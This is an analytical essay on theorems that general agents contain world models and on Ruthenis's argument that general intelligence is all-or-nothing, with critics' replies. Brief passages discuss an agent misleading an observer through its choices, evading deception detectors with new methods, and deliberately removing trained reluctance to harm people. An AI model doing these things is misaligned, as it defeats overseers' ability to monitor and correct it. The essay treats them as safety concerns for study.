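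### Goal depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and a fixed probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. An example is a simplified town where the states are junctions and the actions are turns. If a driver who tries to cross a bridge succeeds seven times in ten and otherwise has to turn back, P is 0.7 for that state, action and outcome.

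A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must reach in order, each of them now, at the next step or eventually. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer a choice between such sequences, in which case its depth is that of the longest one. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine, by taking a fixed series of actions and getting the right result each time, or find an engineer and report the fault.

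The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one:

$$P(\text{the agent achieves the goal})\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\times P(\text{the best possible agent achieves it})$$

If the best possible robot would succeed half the time, a robot with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 40% of the time. The same δ has to hold for every goal up to depth n.

Together, n and δ measure generality within one environment. An agent with a larger n can handle more goals as well as longer ones, since every goal up to that depth counts. Nobody has to choose or weight a list of tasks, but the standard is very demanding. If the agent always fails at just one goal that a better agent would sometimes achieve, δ is 1 and the definition guarantees nothing. n does not measure time, because a driver may take a minute or a month to reach a sub-goal with no deadline.

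### Reading a map from an agent's choices

Theorem 1 limits how far an observer's estimate, written P̂, can be from the true probability:

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When P = 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.2, the limit on the estimate's error is 0.79 at n = 2. This is uninformative, since any probability estimate is within 0.5 of a true value of 0.5. The limit falls to 0.25 at n = 11 and 0.08 at n = 101.

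The proof relies on bets. Suppose an observer gives the driver a goal with two alternatives. She must either sound the horn immediately and then cross the bridge at most k times in five attempts, or flash the headlights immediately and then cross it more than k times in five attempts. The signal doesn't affect the bridge but commits her to one alternative. After that, she can only keep returning to the bridge and trying to cross, so the best driver picks the more likely alternative. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to reach the bridge and try to cross it and one for the outcome, so five attempts and the opening signal make a goal of depth 11.

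| k | Chance of at most k crossings | Chance of more than k | Best signal | Signal allowed if δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | Headlights | Headlights |
| 1 | 3% | 97% | Headlights | Headlights |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | Headlights | Headlights |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | Headlights | Either |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | Horn | Horn |

The best driver switches from headlights to horn at k = 4. An observer who knows nothing about the bridge can deduce from this that P is between 0.69 and 0.87. Richens and colleagues' procedure estimates P by subtracting a half from 4 and dividing by the five attempts, which gives 0.7. This estimate matches the true value exactly only by luck, but with fifty attempts the driver would switch at k = 35, which puts P between 0.69 and 0.71.

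A driver with a failure rate of 0.2 may make the worse bet only if it has at least 80% of the better bet's chance of success. At k = 3 it has 89%, so she may choose either. At k = 2 it has only 19%, so she must choose the better bet. She therefore switches at 3 or 4, which gives an estimate of 0.5 or 0.7.

The observer repeats this for every combination of state, action and outcome, and ends up with a map of the whole environment. The driver's first signal for each goal is enough, so the observer doesn't need to watch her drive or look inside her head.

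### Frequent failures and rare events

The formula multiplies (n − 1) by (1 − δ), so a large enough goal depth makes up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.99 and n = 10,001 may succeed only 1% as often as the best agent, but it meets that minimum on every goal with up to 10,001 sub-goals. For an outcome with a 50% chance, its error limit is 0.07, well below the 0.25 limit for the agent with n = 11 and δ = 0.2.

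This is because in most bets on a large number of attempts, one side is far more likely to win. If a bridge is open half the time, the number of crossings in 5,000 attempts will almost certainly be between 2,400 and 2,600. A driver who bet on more than 2,600 would succeed well under 1% as often as one who bet against it, so even this very poor agent can't make such a bet. An agent that plans very far ahead therefore needs an accurate model even if it usually fails.

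This conclusion depends on the failure rate holding for every goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the failure rate is low on average over the bets. This is closer to engineers' usual practice of reporting agents' average test scores. The upper limit on the average error then has one part that shrinks as the number of attempts grows and another, proportional to the average failure rate, that does not. For example, a driver who is completely wrong about one bridge in ten may do well on average, and setting her longer goals won't correct the errors in her map.

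Even a capable agent may also be ignorant of rare events. Suppose one crossing in a hundred ends in a puncture. At n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the error limit is 0.016, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could act as though punctures never happened. To guarantee an error below 0.001, the agent would need to handle goals with almost 25,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited goal depth need only a sparse model of the more common transitions, which could leave out dangerous events if they are rare.

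### Agents that look only one step ahead

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. Theorem 2 shows that agents that optimise only their next step don't need a world model, so the missing limit is not a defect of the proof. Demski counts these myopic agents as partial agents.

Suppose the driver only has to choose the turning most likely to take her to a given place in one move. She needs to know which turning is best, but she will make the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues complete the argument with an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't infer them from the agent's choices. A myopic agent's behaviour can still show how its actions rank, but it doesn't reveal the probabilities behind the ranking.

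Theorem 2 doesn't cover goals with a single sub-goal that only has to happen eventually, such as getting to the station, but an agent doesn't need a map for these either. If every state can be reached from every other, a driver who wanders at random will find the station sooner or later, and the goal has no deadline.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 had blurred the difference between these cases. It is famous for the claim that anything that controls a system must in some sense be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the controller follows a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state. Nayebi links this weakness to the case of n = 1, where a constant rule may work well enough, although it fails once an agent has to coordinate several steps.

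The theorem implies no sharp division between agents with a world model and agents without one, because the accuracy it requires increases gradually with goal depth. An agent just beyond n = 1 needs hardly any model. A goal of depth 2 is too short for even one attempt at the bridge. Depth 3 allows one attempt, but for an even chance and a failure rate of 0.2, the error limit is still an uninformative 0.56. The limit then tightens gradually, so any threshold is a matter of choice. One option is an error of 0.1, which these agents reach at n = 64. But the theorem sets only a minimum, so a real agent might acquire an accurate model all at once, long before its goals required it.

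### Recovering maps from simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. These were some of the average errors:

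| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every goal depth and amount of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their δ was 1 and Theorem 1 gave no guarantee. The procedure still worked because the agents did fairly well on average.

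Beyond a depth of about 100, longer goals barely improved the estimates. The remaining error was probably in the agents' own models. If an agent acts consistently on a mistaken model, the procedure recovers that model with its mistakes. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically leaves an error of about 0.03, which is close to the error that remained.

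A more serious limitation of the experiment is that each agent already contained an explicit model, built from its training steps, and planned with it. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices, so the results show that it can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent built without a model will develop one.

### Consequences for training and safety

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. Developers can train an agent without giving it a model of the world, but if it can eventually achieve goals that take many steps reliably, it will have learned a model anyway. Training a general agent is therefore at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where nobody can learn how the environment works, no agent can guarantee success on such goals, and agents will have to learn some things as they go.

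The theorem may also help explain emergent capabilities, abilities that a system acquires without being trained for them. An accurate model contains enough information to find a good plan for any well-defined goal. If training on many simple goals forces an agent to learn such a model, the agent may be able to achieve goals it was not trained on. The proof uses only a small family of bets, so Richens and colleagues suggest that mastering certain sets of simple tasks may give an agent enough knowledge, in principle, to do any task.

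They apply the same idea to the evolution of human abilities such as imagination and causal reasoning, which other theories attribute to complicated social lives or uncertain food supplies. They say simple navigation might have been enough to produce these abilities, if our ancestors had to get it right the first time because failure could kill them. But the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which isn't true if an agent can die.

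An observer could extract a model of the environment from an agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. Several safety proposals need an accurate predictive model, and developers may not understand the environment well enough to build one. The extracted model would improve as the agent got better at goals that take many steps, which is when the checks would matter most. But the model could leave out rare accidents. The proof also assumes that the agent really pursues whatever goal the observer gives it. An agent with its own aims could deliberately mislead the observer through its choices. It would then often fail at the goals it was given, and the theorem would no longer guarantee an accurate model.

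### Agents that randomise, see less or do less

Theorem 1 assumes that an agent always acts the same way in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. A driver who tosses a coin to choose between horn and headlights will succeed half the time whatever the bridge is like. Because this is at least half as often as the best driver, an agent with δ = 0.5 can make every bet without knowing anything about the bridge. When δ is lower, a coin toss is no longer good enough, and the agent has to favour the likelier side when the two chances are far enough apart. The observer still gets a less precise map from an agent that chooses at random. For an even chance and δ = 0.2, the limit at depth 101 is 0.13 instead of 0.08.

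The result also holds for agents that can't see which state they are in. A driver in thick fog who turns at random will still reach the bridge as many times as the goal requires, because she has no deadline. She may even achieve the goal without realising it. She needs to know P to get the opening bet right, but she doesn't have to get anything else right. Cifuentes points out that these goals don't test whether an agent can move around intelligently, and that the result might not hold if agents were penalised for taking too long.

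He also notes that the result depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world. If everything looks the same to the agent and its goals refer only to what it can observe, it can be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. Nayebi uses goals about observations and shows that an agent that rarely bets badly must remember enough to distinguish pasts that call for clearly different predictions. But the agent's low failure rate does not determine the probabilities behind what it sees, and no theorem of this kind can show that it must make distinctions its goals never test.

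Cifuentes's other extension covers less general agents and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough to estimate P. The earlier bets contain many alternatives, since three crossings in five attempts can happen in ten different orders. Suppose the town has a second bridge, where P is 0.3. The best driver would rather bet on failing three times in a row (34%) than on crossing at the first attempt (30%), but would rather bet on crossing at the first attempt than on failing four times in a row (24%). These two choices put P between 0.28 and 0.32. The error also shrinks faster as n grows, at a rate of log n/n instead of 1/√n.

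The proof therefore needs less generality than the title of the original theorem suggests. The observer estimates each transition separately, so an agent that can handle bets only about the north of the town must contain a map of the north but may know nothing about the south. An agent's model has to cover more of the world as its goals range more widely, and has to be more accurate as its goals get deeper. A partially general agent may have a model that is incomplete, inaccurate or both.

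### When the environment changes

Alice is in trouble when a street closes, but Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the probabilities never change. In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) concluded that an agent whose environment may change must know what causes what.

For example, suppose a red flag flies whenever the bridge is closed. While the town stays the same, a driver doesn't need to know whether the keeper raises the flag because the bridge is closed or the bridge closes because the flag is up. But if the flag jams in the raised position, she does need to know, because she should ignore the flag in the first case and take another road in the second.

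Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all environments, if an agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, its choices reveal the full causal structure of whatever affects its success. As with the bets, an observer recovers this structure by mixing the possible changes in different proportions and noting where the agent's decision switches. If the agent falls slightly short of the best decision, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after such changes.

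The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predicting whether the bridge is open. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites, extends the result to decisions that do affect it. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent has a suitable policy ready for each change, so they don't explain how it would notice that the flag was stuck.

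Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems and conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals in the same environment. An agent could therefore be very general across goals and still be unable to cope when its environment changes.

### The giant lookup table

None of these theorems shows that an agent has a map in the way that Beth does. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, a forum post, describes what people usually have in mind, which is that goal-driven behaviour requires at least an internal goal, a world model and a mechanism that runs the model repeatedly while the agent searches for the best action. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. In a neural network, the information must be somewhere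 in the internal activity that produces its choices, but it may be so spread out that no part looks like a map. The conference version of the paper (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is more careful than "need", which suggests that the agent uses the model.

The hard case is a lookup table that lists an action for every goal and every possible history. If the entries are good enough, the theorem applies to the table, and an observer can work out from it how often the bridge is open. But the table never predicts anything or compares two plans. Its entries need not have been learned either, since someone with a world model could have calculated them, or they could all be right by luck. Richens and colleagues write that a general agent "must have learned" a model, but their proof is about the finished policy, however it was produced.

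One reply is that no such table could exist, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth under Cifuentes's formula. For an environment with just two states and two actions, the formula gives about 10⁷⁷ goals of depth 2. An agent that handled all of them would have to compute most of its answers instead of storing them.

This reply works against a table that covers every goal, but the proof uses far fewer goals. The environment in Richens and colleagues' experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With fifty attempts in each bet, a table of about 100,000 entries could hold the right opening move for every bet, and another 400 entries could hold directions from each state to every other, all of which would fit easily on a phone. The table would make every bet correctly, and an observer could recover an accurate map from it, but it would lack entries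 for nearly all other goals. This weakens the argument about emergent capabilities, because a system can contain all the information a task requires and still be unable to do it if it has no planner to turn that information into actions.

Alice could be working from a table of this sort. If she had memorised a route between every pair of addresses, a friend could draw much of the town from her answers, but she might still get lost when a street closed. Memorising routes for closures too would be impractical, because a town with 100 streets has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of open and closed streets. Beth can handle closures with only the map and a way of finding routes on it. An agent of realistic size that copes with all those combinations can't store a separate answer for each one. It might still rely on hundreds of separate shortcuts, each good for a few streets, so the theorems don't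 show that all general agents share a single mechanism.

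## The argument that general intelligence is all or nothing

In the LessWrong essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues that all general agents share a single mechanism, which a system either has or lacks. He thinks a system with this mechanism works differently from every system without it and can become far more capable. He says this one belief is why his predictions differ so sharply from those of people who are more optimistic about AI safety.

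### The premises

We can set out his argument in six steps:

1. Some important capacities are all or nothing.
2. Some capacities have only one correct form.
3. Human thought can represent any mathematical object, given enough time and paper.
4. Any agent in a world larger than its own mind needs this ability.
5. General intelligence is a planner that can use any concept the mind forms, however new, and it can't run without a goal.
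6. So a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and all systems that have it have the same kind.

Ruthenis's example of an all-or-nothing capacity is Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can, if it has enough time and memory. Suppose a machine reads a line of text and has one counter, which it can raise, lower and test for zero. It can check whether the brackets in the text match by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, but there are many questions it can never answer. With a second counter, it can answer any yes-or-no question that any computer can. A third counter makes it faster but doesn't let it answer any more questions.

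His example of a capacity with only one correct form is probability theory. A few reasonable requirements determine its rules, and anyone who breaks them can end up accepting bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will stay dry. She will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. She spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather.

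The premise about human thought rests on our ability to group things. When a problem has too many parts to hold in mind, people treat many parts as one, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a crowd of traders becomes a market. The new object has its own rules, just as a ball behaves differently from the particles inside it, but people learn these rules too. Ruthenis concludes that if mathematics can describe everything in the world, humans can understand any system and solve problems in any environment. Some systems are too complicated for one head, but he considers this a limit on how much a person can keep in mind, which pen and paper can ease.

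He argues that agents need this ability because none can store a complete model of a world that includes their own minds. The world has regularities at many levels, from quantum mechanics to geopolitics, so a small mind can summarise it. But an agent can't know beforehand what kind of rules it will find at the next level, so he thinks it has to be able to model anything.

### A planner for new concepts

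A mind might form a new concept without knowing how to use it. Ruthenis therefore distinguishes the ability to build concepts from the ability to plan with them, and he uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to plan.

He illustrates it with tic-tac-toe. Suppose you forget everything you know about the game. Someone explains the rules and gives you an hour to prepare for a few rounds against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects you to win easily. (If you also moved at random, you would win about 58% of the games in which you went first.) You could prepare by playing games in your head, but he thinks the most important step is an earlier one, when you work out from the rules alone that the centre is a good square. It lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and a side square on two. This gives you the start of a strategy before you have played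 any games, even in your head.

He contrasts this with an animal that tastes a new fruit and learns at the same moment what the fruit is and whether to eat it. The animal gets the concept and the rule for using it from the same experience. But a person can learn from one sentence that a "fork" is a move that threatens two lines at once, and start planning forks straight away.

Ruthenis draws the sharp line between a planner that accepts any concept the mind can build and one that accepts only the kinds it has already learned to handle. He says this distinction is yes-or-no because Turing-completeness is.

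The planner also needs a goal, which can be anything and can change at any time. You can't answer "What should I do in this game?" until you know whether you want to win or to let a child beat you. On this view, generality can't exist without agency, and nobody could build a brilliant AI whose abilities stay within a few safe subjects.

Winning at tic-tac-toe isn't enough to show that a system has the planner. A program that reads the rules from a file could also play without practice, and never lose, by checking all 255,168 possible games. But if someone mentioned that the opponent's screen was broken and hid the left column, a person would see at once how to use this, while the program has no way to represent it. So the planner is distinctive because it accepts concepts of every kind, which no single game can test.

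### Weak AGI

Ruthenis argues that general intelligence can be all or nothing even though people and AI systems differ in ability, because the mechanism can exist before it has much influence. He calls such a system a "weak" AGI. Its planner may have little computing power, much as some people have less working memory than others. The system may seldom use the planner, as people seldom reason carefully when they aren't concentrating. Instincts may override the planner, or the system may not yet have learned to direct it well. He cites humans as an example of a general intelligence growing into its abilities, since they had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilisations.

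Ruthenis regards his disagreement with Yudkowsky on this point as mostly verbal. According to Ruthenis, Yudkowsky says that an AI that could rewrite its own thinking, and so write programs without bugs, would be more general than a human. Ruthenis imagines adding a second AI that deletes the first one's programming skill whenever it develops. The pair can do less than the first AI could alone, but the first AI's planner is as good as before. He thinks humans are in a similar position because we have a complete planner but can't rewrite our instincts. Yudkowsky is comparing whole minds, whereas Ruthenis is comparing only their planners. A weak AGI is a partially general agent if it is judged by what it can do.

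A weak AGI might be too feeble to do much harm, but Ruthenis doubts that practising safety on one would help, because learned habits would still produce nearly all of its behaviour. For example, suppose the planner makes 2% of the decisions, habits make the other 98%, and both go wrong equally often. Engineers have one method that corrects 90% of the mistakes due to habits and none of the planner's, and another that corrects 90% of the planner's mistakes and none of those due to habits. The table shows what share of all mistakes each method corrects.

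| Method | Planner makes 2% of decisions | Planner makes 90% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at habits | 88% | 9% |
| Aimed at the planner | 2% | 81% |

Engineers who tested both methods on the weak system would keep the one aimed at habits. That method would fail as the planner took over, and Ruthenis expects that the AI would be smarter than the engineers by then.

He gives several reasons why controlling habits would not amount to controlling the planner. A tool that detects deception by watching the parts of a network that normally produce it would miss a new method the system had just invented. Training might make an AI reluctant to harm people, but only in the kinds of situations it met in training. The AI might even remove the reluctance deliberately, as a person with a phobia can choose to have exposure therapy.

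The weak stage might also be very short. Ruthenis suspects an "agency overhang", meaning that developers already use far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence would need, but don't yet know how to train one. Once somebody finds out how, the first AGI could pass from weak to superhuman within a few steps of a single training run. He compares this to "grokking", in which a network gradually builds the parts of a method and then improves abruptly once they fit together.

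Developers might fail to recognise a weak AGI even if the stage lasted for years. If a language model is told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. Ruthenis suggests that the model has a procedure with a slot for any name, so it is adapting only in a way it has already learned. Larger procedures, with slots for whole kinds of problem, could make a system look creative even if it had no general planner. When he wrote, he put the chance that GPT-4 was already a weak AGI below 2%.

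### A low bar

A reader called cfoster0 pointed out in the comments on the essay that Turing-completeness is easy to achieve. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. At each step, an off cell turns on if the cell to its right is on, and an on cell turns off if both of its neighbours are on. With the right starting row, these two rules can carry out any computation. If minds have a similar threshold, cfoster0 argues, AI systems may have crossed it long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of 1995, and all the differences that matter would be among systems already past it.

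A universal machine can be too slow to be useful. The machine with two counters can compute everything that a laptop can. To store the numbers a, b and c, it can set one counter to 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ. If all three numbers are 10, the counter stands at about 590 trillion, and the machine needs at least that many steps to add one to any of them.

Ruthenis replies that general intelligence is a planner that requires Turing-completeness, not Turing-completeness itself. He adds that the planner is worth having only when it can draw on a detailed model of the world and a large stock of habits, and that the networks of 1995 had neither. If the planner worked without them, he would expect researchers to have discovered it last century.

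This reply explains why simple universal machines aren't intelligent, but it weakens the case for a sharp line. A skill can depend on a yes-or-no condition and still come in degrees. For example, you either have a driving licence or you don't, but licensed drivers range from terrible to superb. If the planner also needs a detailed model and many habits, which can both grow gradually, its usefulness could too.

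AIXI is an ideal agent whose planner accepts any model that a computer could represent. cfoster0 observes that planners this general, even versions that a computer can run, have not brought improvements to match their generality, and that researchers have gained much more from other changes. Ruthenis answers that general intelligence is the algorithm that finds such changes systematically. cfoster0 doubts that one simple algorithm is responsible for these gains. A strategy like the scientific method applies almost everywhere, but most of the progress lies in the particular things that people learn by using it.

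AIXI also shows that Ruthenis must mean more than generality, since it is completely general but no computer could run it. He says that a general intelligence finds good strategies for a new environment "without needing a lot of trial-and-error". He also accepts that training ever larger language models on ever more varied problems would eventually produce AGI, but expects the cost to be ruinous. So the systems he has in mind are both general and efficient, and efficiency comes in degrees. If one system needs ten examples to master a new subject and another needs a thousand, his argument doesn't establish whether both are general or only the first.

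### Whether human thought is universal

Ruthenis's main evidence that there is no limit to the kinds of things humans can understand is that nobody has found anything people can't model. If humans had only a collection of special abilities, he would expect us to watch octopuses carry out successful plans and never understand why they worked. But we can usually work out what an animal is doing and how it helps. cfoster0 replies that animals and the rest of the universe baffled people at first, and that people came to understand them by accumulating observations and tools over many generations. Ruthenis agrees that this work was necessary but says that the ability to do it is what needs explaining, because a pocket calculator could run forever without discovering physics.

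Another commenter asks how we would know if some things were beyond our understanding. A mouse presumably doesn't notice that it is missing algebra. We know of no such limits, which is some evidence that we have none, but that evidence is weaker than it looks if we would be unable to recognise one.

Even if people can represent everything, they may not be able to solve problems in every domain. Many schoolchildren can understand what it means to find the two prime factors of a 1,000-digit number, but if both factors are large, no one can find them. Ruthenis would call this a limit of quantity. But if limits of quantity don't count against humans, we need a reason to count them against chimpanzees, which also have memory and can learn. A sceptical reader of the essay reports seeing a binary difference between Turing-complete minds and lesser ones only when assuming infinite memory. Real brains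 and computers have finite memories, so strictly speaking none of them is Turing-complete, and how much memory they have is a matter of degree.

One commenter estimates that the conscious mind can reliably follow only tens of steps, so a person without paper is far from universal. If we let people use notebooks when we compare them with language models, we should let the models use them too.

The claim that every agent in a large world needs this ability is the least convincing premise. A mouse lives in a world much larger than its mind and will never understand chemistry or geopolitics, but mice thrive. They rely on the world's regularities as we do, but on fewer of them. Ruthenis could restrict the premise to agents that must cope with any environment. It would then be true almost by definition, but it would give no reason to think that less general agents can't exist.

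### Humans and other animals

A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but humans have built skyscrapers and sent probes to other planets. Ruthenis attributes the difference to the planner. cfoster0 thinks language and culture can explain it without a new mechanism. A chimpanzee learns from its own experience and by watching others, and much of what it discovers is lost when it dies. People can tell each other what they have learned, so each generation starts with better concepts and tools than the last. This progress is gradual, though it looks sudden compared with evolution.

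Biology gives this explanation some support. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only several million years ago, which isn't long for a new way of thinking to evolve, and the human brain has no obviously new part to house one. Still, a small change in how existing parts connect might have been enough to produce one.

Ruthenis replies that language and culture depend on the planner. Hearing the rules of a game is useful only to someone who can make plans from a description, so a species without the planner would gain little from being able to describe things. He therefore treats "humans have language" and "humans have language and a general planner" as the same explanation. cfoster0 prefers the shorter one because other animals already seem to form abstract ideas and plan with them, and there is no clear sign that language required a further kind of planning.

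Another reader objects that if language and culture were enough, more species should have developed at least a simple culture like that of early humans. This reader suspects that some initial mental ability allowed genes and culture to start improving each other. A different commenter thinks hands were the key, since an animal that can make and throw things has more use for extra intelligence than one that can't. Either could be right, because humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, speech, hands and culture all at once. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, so we can't tell from comparing the two species which difference was decisive.

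Engineers can change one thing at a time in AI systems, so these systems ought to help, but the two sides interpret the same behaviour differently. cfoster0 thinks language models have language without having acquired a universal planner, which would show that language doesn't require one. Ruthenis denies that they have language in the relevant sense and describes their conversation as reflexes. If a model clearly planned with a concept someone had just explained to it, Ruthenis could conclude that it had the planner, and cfoster0 could conclude that no special planner was necessary. Ruthenis suggested during the exchange that the two of them might not get further without mathematical theories and experiments to test those theories.

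### A threshold on a gradual trend

Another of Ruthenis's critics treats universality as a threshold but doesn't expect an AI to change suddenly on crossing it. On this view, a system's learned methods gradually become more complex and general, and the system itself gradually becomes more adaptable and goal-directed. Language models may already have crossed the threshold without anyone noticing, and the problems of controlling them would be much the same before and after the crossing.

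Ruthenis replies that learning becomes self-sustaining once a system crosses the threshold. The system can then form a concept, plan with it, use the results to form another, and continue without help, whereas before it needed experiments or human feedback to improve its methods for each new subject.

A different commenter offers some simple mathematics that shows how both could be partly right. Suppose each new idea leads on average to r further ideas, each of which leads to r more. One idea then produces a total of

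$$1+r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

| r | Total ideas | 1 ÷ total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | No limit | 0 |

The total increases slowly, then quickly, and at r = 1 the ideas never run out. This threshold is real, but the system crosses it by gaining a little more of what it already had, without any new part. The last column falls in a straight line as r rises, so someone who had measured it at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 could predict the threshold. Physicists use the same method to predict when a nuclear reactor will sustain its own chain reaction. The method requires measuring the right quantity, and there is no agreed way to count how many ideas an AI's ideas lead to.

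The critic who expects no sudden change also points out that self-sustaining processes already exist. For example, researchers use AI to build better AI, which then helps them with the next improvement. Another such process might speed up progress without causing an immediate leap in ability. Ruthenis expects the new process to be much faster than the existing ones because thinking is quicker than experimenting, as long as scientists' existing data contain enough clues. He cites protein folding, where AI systems found better methods than human experts had. Those systems show that existing data can hold undiscovered answers, but they were narrow, so finding such answers doesn't always take a general planner.

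### Adding tools and memory

One reader of the essay expected AGI to come slowly, from language models with tools and memory. When such a system met an unfamiliar subject, it could search the web, try things out and keep notes on the results. Developers could later train the model on its notes, much as people turn knowledge into skill through practice. The system would become more general with each subject it learned. It would also do much of its thinking in text that people could read, so the reader thought developers would get several attempts at making it safe.

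On memory plug-ins, Ruthenis says that recording facts matters less than acquiring new instincts. A learner who reads "check the mirror" from a card before every turn is not yet a skilled driver. He suspects that current training methods shape language models in the wrong way, and that memory plug-ins or small changes to their design won't easily correct this. He calls this his weakest claim and gives it a probability of about 70%.

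By the standard of Ruthenis's example, though, notes might be enough. If a system reads the rules of a new game, writes down that the centre lies on four lines, and then uses that note to choose its moves, it has formed a concept and planned with it. The definition of the planner doesn't require the concept to be stored inside the network. A system that could do this with some kinds of concept and not others would be a counterexample to the binary thesis, unless Ruthenis could show that it was only filling slots in procedures it already had.

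### Degrees and sudden jumps

Ruthenis counts Yudkowsky and Soares among those who expect a sharp discontinuity when AI becomes general, though he warns that they may not accept his framing. On their If Anyone Builds It page, they say that generality is not all or nothing and that human intelligence is not universal. For example, people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game.

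Someone can believe that generality comes in degrees and still expect a jump. No physically possible mind could solve every problem. For instance, someone could choose a long random string of letters and publish a scrambled version that nobody can unscramble in practice. A tiny program that stores the original string could output it, while a vastly more intelligent system without the string couldn't. So perfect generality is impossible, and all real minds fall short of it to some degree. But humans can still learn remarkably more than chimpanzees, and an AI might someday make a similar leap. Dismissing such differences because generality comes in degrees would be an instance of the continuum fallacy, which treats the absence of a sharp boundary as proof that there is no important difference. For example, some men are bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest.

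The fallacy has a counterpart that also matters here. A large difference between humans and chimpanzees doesn't show that an all-or-nothing mechanism caused it. The existence of such a mechanism and the likelihood of a sudden rise in ability are separate questions, and people have combined the answers in different ways:

| | All-or-nothing property? | Sudden rise in ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | Yes | Expected |
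| Yudkowsky and Soares | No | Expected, according to Ruthenis |
| cfoster0 | None still to come | Not expected |
| The critic who sees a threshold on a trend | Yes | Not expected |

### What each view predicts

A commenter who doubts the binary thesis proposed testing it by measuring fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The commenter predicted that a good test would find a modest amount in the language models of 2023 and a fairly steady increase afterwards. Ruthenis expected these models to have none. He thought AGI would need a significant advance in design, which would probably come within ten years, and that ability would rise very quickly soon after.

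A steady rise in test scores would count against Ruthenis's prediction but not against the thesis that general intelligence is all or nothing. A weak AGI's scores would come mostly from habits, and its planner could be present long before it made a visible difference. Ruthenis complains that people who expect AGI from larger language models can always say the next model will be large enough. His critics could make a similar complaint about a planner that may already exist but have no noticeable effect.

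Ruthenis suggests testing for general intelligence by guiding an AI through an obscure branch of mathematics in many small steps. Each step would be easy, but the AI could reach the end only by reusing concepts it had formed on the way. He prefers this to training an AI only on what people knew up to a certain date and seeing whether it makes later discoveries. If those discoveries came a year or two after the cutoff, the AI might succeed just by combining a known result in physics with one in biology, which no human had done because no human knew both. If they came eighty years after, most people would fail the test as well, and an AI that passed might already be dangerous.

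Until someone runs a test like this, the case for the thesis depends on a chain of arguments. One reader compares it to a tower of blocks in which every piece has to hold. Ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, would have only a 35% chance of all being right. Ruthenis objects that many of his claims rest directly on facts about human thinking and don't depend on one another. He is right about some of them, but the conclusion that general intelligence is binary requires several premises to all be true.

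### Learning safety by trial and error

When a bridge falls, engineers usually find out why and build the next one differently. If AI becomes general gradually, developers can learn from failures in the same way, because each system will be only slightly more capable than the last and its faults will resemble those they have already seen. But if Ruthenis is right, the methods that worked on earlier systems will fail when the planner takes control, and that failure may leave nobody able to try again.

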